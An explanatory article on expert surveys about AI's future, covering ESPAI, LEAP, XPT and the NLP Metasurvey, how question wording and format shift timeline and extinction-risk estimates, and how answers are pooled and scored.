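# Asking AI Experts What They Believe, What They Want and What Others Will Say

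## Three kinds of survey question and what each one measures

In an expert survey on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers ask people who build or study the technology for their judgments about its future, such as when machines will reach a given ability, how that will affect jobs and society, and how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 2009. There is no established method for forecasting AI, so asking the people closest to it seems a sensible place to start, even though building a system takes different skills from predicting when someone will build the next one. The results depend on which experts are asked and on whether they are asked what they want, what they expect to happen or what they think other experts will say.

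Four projects have put such questions to experts on a large scale. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The panel repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters (people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, experts and superforecasters forecast catastrophic risks and tried to persuade one another. The NLP Community Metasurvey, also from 2022, asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, to give their own views and predict their colleagues' views.

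*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone has put them to use. A survey organiser could ask the same expert what date they would prefer for HLMI, when they think it will come, and what date they think most experts will give.

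Asking for the preferred date is a preference question, which is about what the respondent wants or would choose. A familiar example is asking people how they intend to vote. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Questions about which policies respondents support are also preference questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected policy preferences alongside forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as worker retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Later events cannot prove such an answer false, although they may make the respondent regret it.

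"When will HLMI arrive?" is an own-forecast question. Respondents say what they personally think will happen, usually as a probability or a year. In the 2023 ESPAI, the pooled answer was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which can eventually be compared with what happens.

An expected-consensus question asks what most experts will say, and can be about their present or future opinions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the NLP Community Metasurvey, in which respondents first agreed or disagreed with a statement and then predicted what share of the field would agree with it. LEAP includes questions about what its own panel will say years from now.

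### One panel, three answers

In this made-up example, five experts answer all three questions about HLMI. Each expert's own forecast is the year by which they think HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving.

| Panelist | Preferred year | Own forecast | Expected panel median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2080 | 2035 | 2050 |
| B | 2050 | 2040 | 2055 |
| C | 2070 | 2045 | 2055 |
| D | 2060 | 2050 | 2055 |
| E | 2100 | 2060 | 2060 |
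| Middle answer | 2070 | 2045 | 2055 |

Panelist A wants HLMI to arrive no earlier than 2080, thinks it will probably come by 2035 and expects the panel to settle on 2050. These answers are consistent, because A's wishes need not affect A's forecast, and that forecast only loosely limits what A can expect colleagues to say. A does need some explanation for the 15-year gap between the two forecasts, perhaps that the others have not seen the latest results or are cautious about what they put in writing. An expert without any such explanation would have reason to move towards the group. But many experts do think, sometimes correctly, that they know something their peers have missed.

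A newspaper could report 2070, 2045 or 2055 as the date experts give for HLMI, and each would fairly summarize one column. All five panelists have also misjudged their own panel, since each expects a later median than the actual 2045. Michael and colleagues call such mistakes "false sociological beliefs". A panel can be well informed about the technology and still make them, because they are errors about people.

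### Why elections differ from technologies

In an election, these questions are much more closely related. The result is the sum of the voters' choices, so predicting the winner means predicting how other people will vote, even if the question doesn't mention them. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2011) compares two common wordings. The preference question asks, "If the election were held today, who would you vote for?", while the expectation question asks voters to set aside their own plans and say who they think will win. The expectation question gave more accurate forecasts, and in Rothschild and Wolfers' model of the answers, voters respond as if they had polled twenty of their friends. What voters know about their friends is direct evidence about the result because their friends' votes are part of it.

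Whether and when HLMI arrives depends on somebody building machines that can do the work, which takes algorithms, chips, money and electricity. Experts' opinions influence this only partly and indirectly, because they steer funding and regulation and some of the experts are building the systems themselves. If every member of a panel moved their forecast ten years earlier overnight, the machines would come little or no sooner. There is no vote count that turns opinions into an outcome, as there is in an election. Michael and colleagues attach the same caution to their own results, writing that the issues in their survey "cannot be resolved by majority vote".

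A forecast of HLMI and a forecast of what experts say about HLMI can therefore differ. Someone may know the panel well but know nothing about AI, or the reverse. How much the forecasts differ depends largely on when the experts give their opinion. Opinions given today can reflect only what the experts know now. But if machines are plainly doing all human work in 2060, most experts will say so in 2060, so predicting what they will say then is close to predicting what machines will be able to do.

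One of LEAP's questions, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), relies on this. AGI here means, roughly, a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of their labour. No statistical office publishes such a figure, so the organisers asked the panel to judge whether the threshold has been passed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. The closeness of this date to ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI means little, because HLMI includes physical work, requires only that the machines be feasible, and does not depend on majority agreement. A panel may also reach its verdict before or after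 the event itself, particularly where the threshold is hard to see or the membership has changed.

### Pooling many answers into one

A survey's headline result is usually a single pooled figure, which depends on how the answers are combined. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. The five own forecasts in the table have a mean of 2046 and a median of 2045. If panelist E answered 2300 instead of 2060, the mean would rise to 2094, decades later than any date the other four gave, but the median would stay at 2045. If E answered "never", it would be impossible to calculate a mean year, but the median would still be 2045.

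Probabilities stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how far one extreme answer can shift the mean, but it can still shift it. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The mean was 9%, because some respondents gave much higher figures. Neither number is the correct one, because the median describes a typical respondent but doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are, while the mean includes their worry in full, along with any careless answers.

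When people divide 100% between several scenarios, the median probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people split their probabilities between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for each scenario is 30%, so the medians total only 90%. The means are 33.3% each and total 100%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for reporting means on two questions about overall AI scenarios, although it reports medians for most other forecasts.

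Grace and colleagues pool whole distributions. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's pairs, then average the curves year by year. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047. An extreme respondent has limited influence on that date, because nobody's probability for a given year can go below zero. Suppose the five imaginary panelists put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, an average of 60%. When E switches to 2300, E's chance for 2050 drops to about zero and the average drops to 52%. The averaged curve now crosses 50% a little before 2050, fairly near the median and far from the mean of 2094.

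The same technique can separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree with one another, neither of which a median shows. Murphy and colleagues found that across the LEAP questions where panelists could express uncertainty, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation and disagreement 51%. But they do not recommend the averaged distribution as the most accurate forecast. Even when each person's forecasts are well calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, the average of those forecasts is not well calibrated.

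### Rewarding honest forecasts

Pooling answers cannot fix the ones that respondents did not mean. Meteorologists faced this problem early, because weather services wanted to grade their forecasters and the forecasters learned to adjust their forecasts to score well. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that working out how a forecast will score is often easier than analysing the weather, and proposed a score that would give forecasters no advantage for tailoring their forecasts to it.

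For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is a penalty. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, write it this way: a forecaster who reports the probability q pays (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Perfect foresight costs 0 and confident error costs 1. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it runs from 0 to 2.) Suppose the forecaster really believes the probability is p. The penalty they expect to pay is

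p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster's report, q, does not affect the term p(1 − p). The term (p − q)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and many natural-looking rules lack it. One example is a penalty equal to the unsquared distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 − q if the event happens and q if it doesn't. Under this rule, the same forecaster's expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

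The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as candour, because p(1 − p) shrinks as a well-founded belief moves towards 0 or 1. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, whereas the actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19. LEAP applies the Brier score to its probability questions and awards prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues warn that the incentive to be honest may fail if the payment is not proportional to the score, since a large prize for the top few can make it worthwhile to gamble on extreme forecasts.

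### When nobody can check the answer

That derivation assumes that somebody will check the outcome and reward the forecaster accordingly. For rain that takes a day. An expert who named 2047 in the 2023 round of ESPAI has to wait 24 years, and a reward that distant does little to make anyone think harder now. The organisers also cannot find out who forecasts well in time to use the knowledge. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that some questions never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy prevented, since nobody observes the world in which the government did not adopt it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes its subject, the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster, as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback".

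Scoring forecasts of extinction has a more serious problem than delay, because nobody would remain to impose the penalty if humanity died out. Only the survival half of the formula counts, so the expected penalty becomes (1 − p)q². Unless forecasters are certain of extinction, they minimize this penalty by answering q = 0, even if they believe the risk is higher, whereas the same scoring rule gives them a reason to answer honestly about rain.

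Organisers can still score forecasters today by comparing their answers with each other's. As one precedent, Karger and colleagues cite the beauty contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which newspaper readers pick the prettiest faces and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice of all the entrants. Paying experts on that basis turns an own-forecast question into an expected-consensus question, because experts who want the prize have to predict what the panel will say and need to consider HLMI only as far as the panel does.

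## Asking for personal forecasts: how wording moves AI timelines

Researchers who take part in ESPAI give their own forecasts. AI Impacts pays them for taking part but not for agreeing with anyone, so they have no reason to guess what the other respondents will say. Experts have given their own forecasts in many other surveys too, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 surveys about when HLMI will arrive. ESPAI is especially useful for judging how stable the answers are, because AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions since 2016 and gives different versions of them to random groups of respondents.

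### The case for asking directly

A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years is stating a personal view about the technology. If the same researcher predicts that colleagues will say 30 years, the organiser can't tell whether the researcher agrees with them or thinks they are badly wrong. This matters because many researchers believe they hold unusual views. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist, 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". A question about the typical view would have missed what more than half of them thought. It would also have relied on their knowledge of their colleagues' views, which the NLP Community Metasurvey found to be patchy.

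Direct questions also help keep the answers independent. When many people guess separately, some of their errors cancel out, so the average can be fairly accurate even if most of the guesses are poor. Experts predicting a panel's answers are likely to start from the last published survey, and then they all share its errors. If an organiser asks similar people the same direct question each year and the pooled date moves, opinion about the technology has probably changed, whereas a shift in what experts expect their colleagues to say might only mean that they have read about the previous survey.

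Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, makes a more practical argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). People who decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology are already relying on guesses about the future. Where no trustworthy model exists, Grace argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-makers' own unstated ones. Grace does not call the forecasts reliable, and puts their inconsistency across different versions of a question first among the survey's weaknesses.

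### How ESPAI collects forecasts

In 2023 AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. For the smaller 2022 round, AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML and received 738 responses (17%).

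A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but implied a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The bigger worry is that people who reply may think differently from those who don't, so the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered payment to 1,003 researchers and none to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50.

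The team then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. This lower response rate probably made the pooled date later, but because the shortfall was small, only by a year or so, which is little compared with the effects of wording.

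Each respondent saw only some of the questions. The survey randomly assigned each person to forecast either HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It also randomly assigned each person one of two formats for all their timing forecasts. Random assignment should give the groups similar opinions, so if their answers differ by much more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the questions.

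In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will arrive within set numbers of years. Accounts of the survey differ on which numbers of years it used. The questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), has 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI but 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL, and the 2023 round used the same numbers. According to Grace and colleagues, the 40 got into an earlier survey by mistake, and they kept it to keep the rounds comparable.

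### From three answers to one curve

Both formats produce the three pairs needed for the gamma curve. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These happen to be the median answers in the fixed-probabilities group in 2023. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for waiting times, with a density at t years from now of

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

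Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. F(t), the area under the curve from now until t, is the probability that HLMI arrives within t years. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared errors:

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

The best fit for this respondent has a k of about 1.6 and a θ of about 15.5 years. The curve gives 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5% at the three points, very close to the respondent's answers. It also gives probabilities for years the respondent never considered, such as 24% within 10 years and 82% within 40.

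A second respondent, in the fixed-years group, might give that group's median answers of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. A gamma curve fits these less well, giving roughly 13%, 27% and 50%. The average of the two respondents' curves reaches 50% after about 27 years. The published date of 2047, 24 years ahead, comes from averaging 1,714 such curves.

Before the fitting, the researchers removed answers from about 200 people whose probabilities fell as the years went by. Such answers are contradictory, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Some of these people seem to have thought that their three percentages had to add up to 100%. The researchers kept answers like "never" and entered them as 100 million years.

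### Fixed years give later dates

The two respondents in the example disagree widely, although each is typical of a randomly chosen group. One gives 50% at 20 years and 82% at 40 years, while the other gives 30% and 50%. The pooled results show the same pattern. In 2023, the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. The 837 in the fixed-years group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from mixing the two formats equally, and a survey using only one would have reported a date seven years earlier or ten years later.

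Grace and colleagues found later dates under fixed years in all three published rounds, for single tasks and jobs as well as for HLMI. The effect is clear in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of retail salespeople. The median fixed-years respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do that job by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point in that year or earlier. The formats differ even more for FAOL. The median fixed-probabilities respondent expected a 50% chance in 70 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave only a 10% chance within 50 years.

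Nobody has shown why this happens or which format gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the formats equally. People with no firm view may take their timescale from the listed years. An organiser could test this by giving some respondents 10, 20 and 40 years and others 25, 50 and 100. The accidental difference between 40 and 50 years in ESPAI can't settle the question, because the two numbers belong to different milestones.

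The survey is better at measuring change than at estimating a date. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents in the fixed-probabilities format brought their 50% date for HLMI forward by about 12 years (confidence interval roughly 8 to 17 years). This figure compares trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. The wording was the same in both years, so it can't explain the shift. The shift is visible even across formats, since the 2023 fixed-years group gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. But the 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13 years by which the headline forecast moved. Two organisations that ask in different formats a year apart could therefore report a dramatic change of opinion when nobody has changed their mind.

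### All tasks and all occupations

The choice between HLMI and FAOL makes a much bigger difference. The table gives the year in which each pooled forecast reached 50%, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |

(The 2016 counts include answers that later cleaning would have removed, and Grace and colleagues also give that year's FAOL date as 2136.)

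In all three rounds, respondents put FAOL more than 60 years after HLMI, but FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. A surgeon's work can be thought of as one very complicated task or as a collection of smaller ones. Either way, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job.

Even the direction of change depends on the question. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved more than 25 years later. Depending on which date they followed, a reader would have concluded that expert opinion was steady or that experts were losing confidence in AI. Both dates then moved earlier in 2023.

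The gap is much smaller at the 10% level, which the pooled curves in 2023 reached in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. The later FAOL dates also rest on weaker evidence. People in the fixed-years format answered for at most 50 years ahead, and they gave FAOL an average chance of 25% by then. Dates beyond that are extrapolated from a fitted gamma curve, which always rises towards 100% and so implies that FAOL will happen eventually. For this reason, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 rounds, treats 2116 as meaning roughly "maybe never".

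Other forecasts are closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median of 2039 for general AI in 2023 (and 2031 by 2025), and the forecasting group Samotsvety had 2043. ESPAI respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own research area had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. These comparisons make FAOL look like the outlier, but they don't show that the HLMI date is right. The outside forecasts concern differently defined milestones, and one research area covers far less than all human work.

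Most readers hear only about HLMI. AI Impacts first published the HLMI date from the 2022 results before it had analysed the FAOL answers, and warned that the date was probably earlier than an overall estimate would be. Adamczewski later checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave dates for both milestones, and 13 gave neither.

### What could explain the gap

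Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much, but they list several possibilities. The LessWrong post goes through them and finds none completely satisfying.

One possible explanation is that respondents do not think of a job as a task. "Task" may suggest something short and well specified, like translating a page, whereas a job includes vague responsibilities and unexpected problems. Respondents may also picture tasks as mental work and remember plumbing and surgery only when they read "occupation". According to the LessWrong post, some misunderstanding of "task" is the most likely explanation. An organiser could test this by telling a random half of the HLMI group that tasks include physical work and entire occupations. If their dates moved far towards the FAOL dates, the misunderstanding would explain much of the gap.

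Another possible cause is an instruction that appears only with the HLMI question, to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who expect a war or a collapse might give later dates for FAOL, where they can take it into account. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave HLMI a 55% chance within 40 years if science continues undisrupted, and FAOL a 25% chance within 50 years with no such condition. If the two are really the same event, the chance of FAOL should be at least 55% times the chance that science continues undisrupted, which exceeds 25% unless the chance of no disruption is below about 45%. For the instruction to explain these answers, the typical respondent would have to think a major disruption of science more likely than not. Adding the sentence to half of the FAOL questions would be an easy test, but according to the LessWrong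 post, most respondents probably don't read closely enough for it to matter.

The earlier questions could matter more. Before FAOL, respondents forecast when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated, and forecast that too. Someone who has just said that job is a century away would contradict themselves by forecasting that all jobs will be automatable in 20 years. Asking half the group these questions after FAOL instead would show how much they affect the FAOL forecasts.

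The LessWrong post suggests that examples may also have influenced the HLMI group, because forecasting a few fairly easy tasks first could make "every task" sound less demanding. This can't explain the 2022 gap, the largest of the three, because the HLMI question is in the first block of that year's AI Impacts questionnaire and the sample tasks are in the fifth.

Respondents may also have answered the FAOL question as if it asked when employers will actually replace everyone. Both questions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy. If this is the whole explanation, respondents expect firms to keep employing people for more than 50 years after machines could do the work better for less money. An organiser could ask both when machines could do every job and when they will be doing every job. If respondents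 have been confusing the two, their answers to the first question should be much earlier than the existing FAOL answers.

A single experiment could combine these changes by varying five things independently: tasks or occupations, the instruction about disruption, the position of the questions on single jobs, an explicit mention of physical work and whole jobs, and a separate question about adoption. That makes 32 versions. With about 2,500 respondents, as many as answered the two questions in 2023, each version would have fewer than 80, but the organiser could pool versions for analysis. To see whether the disruption instruction narrows the gap between tasks and occupations, for example, the organiser would need to compare only four groups of about 620 people.

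Such an experiment would be best at testing the effects of the instruction and the order of the questions, which the organiser controls completely. Misreadings are harder to test, because people who overlook "feasibility, not adoption" may also overlook a clarification. Interviews can help. Before the surveys, AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud as they answered, which gave the team the idea that people might be reading the questions in these ways.

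The LessWrong post also proposes asking the same people both questions. If people who saw both definitions still gave dates 70 years apart, they would have to believe that the definitions describe different events. If most of them moved the dates closer together, the gap would look more like a result of answering quickly. This wouldn't show which part of the wording had caused the gap, but it would help a reader decide whether experts can believe both 2047 and 2116.

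### Reanalysing the answers

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the dates depend on the statistical methods. One possible source of error was the gamma curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually cannot pass through three points. Sometimes it fits two of them and misses the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared-error formula counts this like any other error of ten percentage points, although the odds have gone from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Adamczewski tried a formula that penalizes such errors more heavily, and also more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither made much difference to the pooled forecast, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

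How individual forecasts are pooled matters more, but mainly for the early and late years. Adamczewski takes the median of everyone's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL, each taken separately, stay almost the same, but the pooled curve becomes steeper. In the early years, a minority with high probabilities pulls the mean above the median, and in the later years a minority with very low probabilities pulls it below. For FAOL, the mean does not reach 80% until 2843. In the forecasts for 2100, respondents form two camps, one almost certain that FAOL will have arrived and the other almost certain that it won't have, so the mean doesn't represent the view of either camp.

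A third method, averaging the odds geometrically, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric result falls to 1.0%. Giving that answer so much weight makes sense if the person has good grounds for being so sure, but is a mistake if they are overconfident. The method doesn't work on the ESPAI answers, because a single probability of 0% or 100% determines the whole result.

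Adamczewski changes the headline forecast most by combining the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. The pooled forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Its 50% date is 26 years later than the published one for HLMI and 43 years earlier than the one for FAOL. Adamczewski argues that if the two questions ask about the same event, a single figure stops people from picking the date they prefer. One objection is that respondents may have had two different events in mind, in which case 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski accepts that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here, but replies that the published dates already combine answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, so anyone who rejects combining answers should reject those dates too.

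He is only moderately confident about combining the two questions, but more confident that a summary should show how much experts disagree. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Part of that spread comes from the wording, since respondents were not all answering the same question.

### Surveys since 2023

The published ESPAI rounds record what researchers thought in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the jump between the last two shows how quickly such results can go out of date. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but had still not published them as of June 2026.

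A smaller poll from February 2026 asked for personal forecasts from people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. It defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses it to do them. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. For a 25% chance, the median of the 48 answers was 2030.

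That definition is close to FAOL, but 2033 is 83 years earlier than the FAOL date from 2023. Part of the gap may come from more than two years of AI progress and from the respondents, a small group who work on these risks, many of them because they expect powerful AI soon. The definition also leaves out the hardest tenth of roles, which could account for many of the years, since FAOL covers every job. Some respondents said that physical work had made their dates later, in one case by one to three years.

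The summit poll also asked everyone for the year at which AGI would reach a given probability. In ESPAI, people asked this way put HLMI half as far away as people asked how likely it was by fixed years. Because the summit poll asked the question only one way, its results can't show how much earlier the format made its dates.

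## Asking for personal forecasts: how wording moves estimates of extinction risk

The median AI researcher in the 2023 ESPAI gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. This result comes from four questions. Grace and colleagues asked everyone the long-run question, in which respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each person also got one of three other questions at random. The general question asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The loss-of-control question asks the same about a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question is the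 general question limited to the next 100 years.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run (extremely bad outcome, given HLMI) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Loss-of-control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A minority of very high answers raises all four means. On the long-run question, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. On the other three questions, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%.

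Some changes of wording change the event that people are forecasting. A deadline excludes extinction after that date, and a named cause excludes extinction from any other cause, so a consistent person should give the same probability as before or a lower one. Definitions and conditions, such as "if HLMI is built", also change the event. Other changes keep the event the same. Estimates shouldn't depend on whether people answer in percentages or odds, which questions came earlier, or whether there is one box to fill in or five. If the estimates differ anyway, at least one version measures people's beliefs poorly.

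### A part that seems likelier than the whole

The answers to the 100-year question fit this logic, with the same median as those to the general question and a slightly lower mean. Extinction because people can't control future AI systems is also one form of extinction caused by future AI advances, so nobody should think it more likely than the broader event. But the loss-of-control group gave a median of 10%, against 5% for the general question, and a mean about three points higher. With random groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap between the means less than one time in a hundred. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, when each group had only about 150 people.

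No respondent saw more than one of these versions, so none contradicted themselves. But the loss-of-control median could not be the higher one if everyone would have answered both versions consistently, so at least some respondents must hold views that shift with the question.

Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent" and do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the more specific question names a cause, while the general question leaves respondents to think of their own route from AI advances to extinction, and those who can't think of one may write a low number. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed scenario likelier than a vaguer one that includes it. Respondents may also have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only the chance that it would end in disaster, in which case 10% and 5% do not conflict. An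 organiser could check by asking a random group for the chance that people lose control of advanced AI and the chance that this would cause extinction or disempowerment, then multiplying the two.

The inconsistency weakens one argument for the headline figure. Katja Grace reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ that if some respondents put the risk at 5% within a century, and others put it at 5% or more from one specific cause, the group must put the total risk at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the loss-of-control answers imply a total of at least 10%, yet the respondents asked directly for the total said 5%.

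The long-run question should produce the highest estimates, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and because the question assumes that HLMI arrives, which should make disaster more likely. But its mean is the lowest, at 9%, even though the people who gave a mean of 16.2% on the general question had also answered this one. They might think that AI could cause extinction before it reaches HLMI, but that risk would have to be at least seven percentage points to explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the worst one. The medians don't show the difference, perhaps because so many people favour round numbers like 5%.

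### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The median differed by at most a factor of two across ESPAI's versions of the extinction question. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on the XPT shows a far larger difference. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

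The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, giving them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a tossed coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. This time respondents expressed the risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier estimates of 5% and 2% equal 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, so the new estimates were lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude.

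Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the result in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) by saying that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. As an example, Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked about extinction from AI. Khan said she was optimistic, and then put the chance at perhaps 15%.

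The lower answers are not necessarily better. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown. The low medians also conflict with the XPT superforecasters' estimate of about 1 in 23,000 for the risk of extinction by 2100 from natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids. If that estimate is even roughly right, the total risk, which also includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, can't be as low as 1 in 15 million.

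The "1 in X" format may also have caused errors. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against using it to compare risks, because readers may take the larger number as the larger risk and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Respondents who made this mistake would have entered larger numbers the more worried they were. But frequencies can be clearer than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. The paper also suggests giving a figure in more than one format. A survey could do this by converting each answer on the screen, so that someone who typed 30,000,000 would also see 0.0000033% and could change it.

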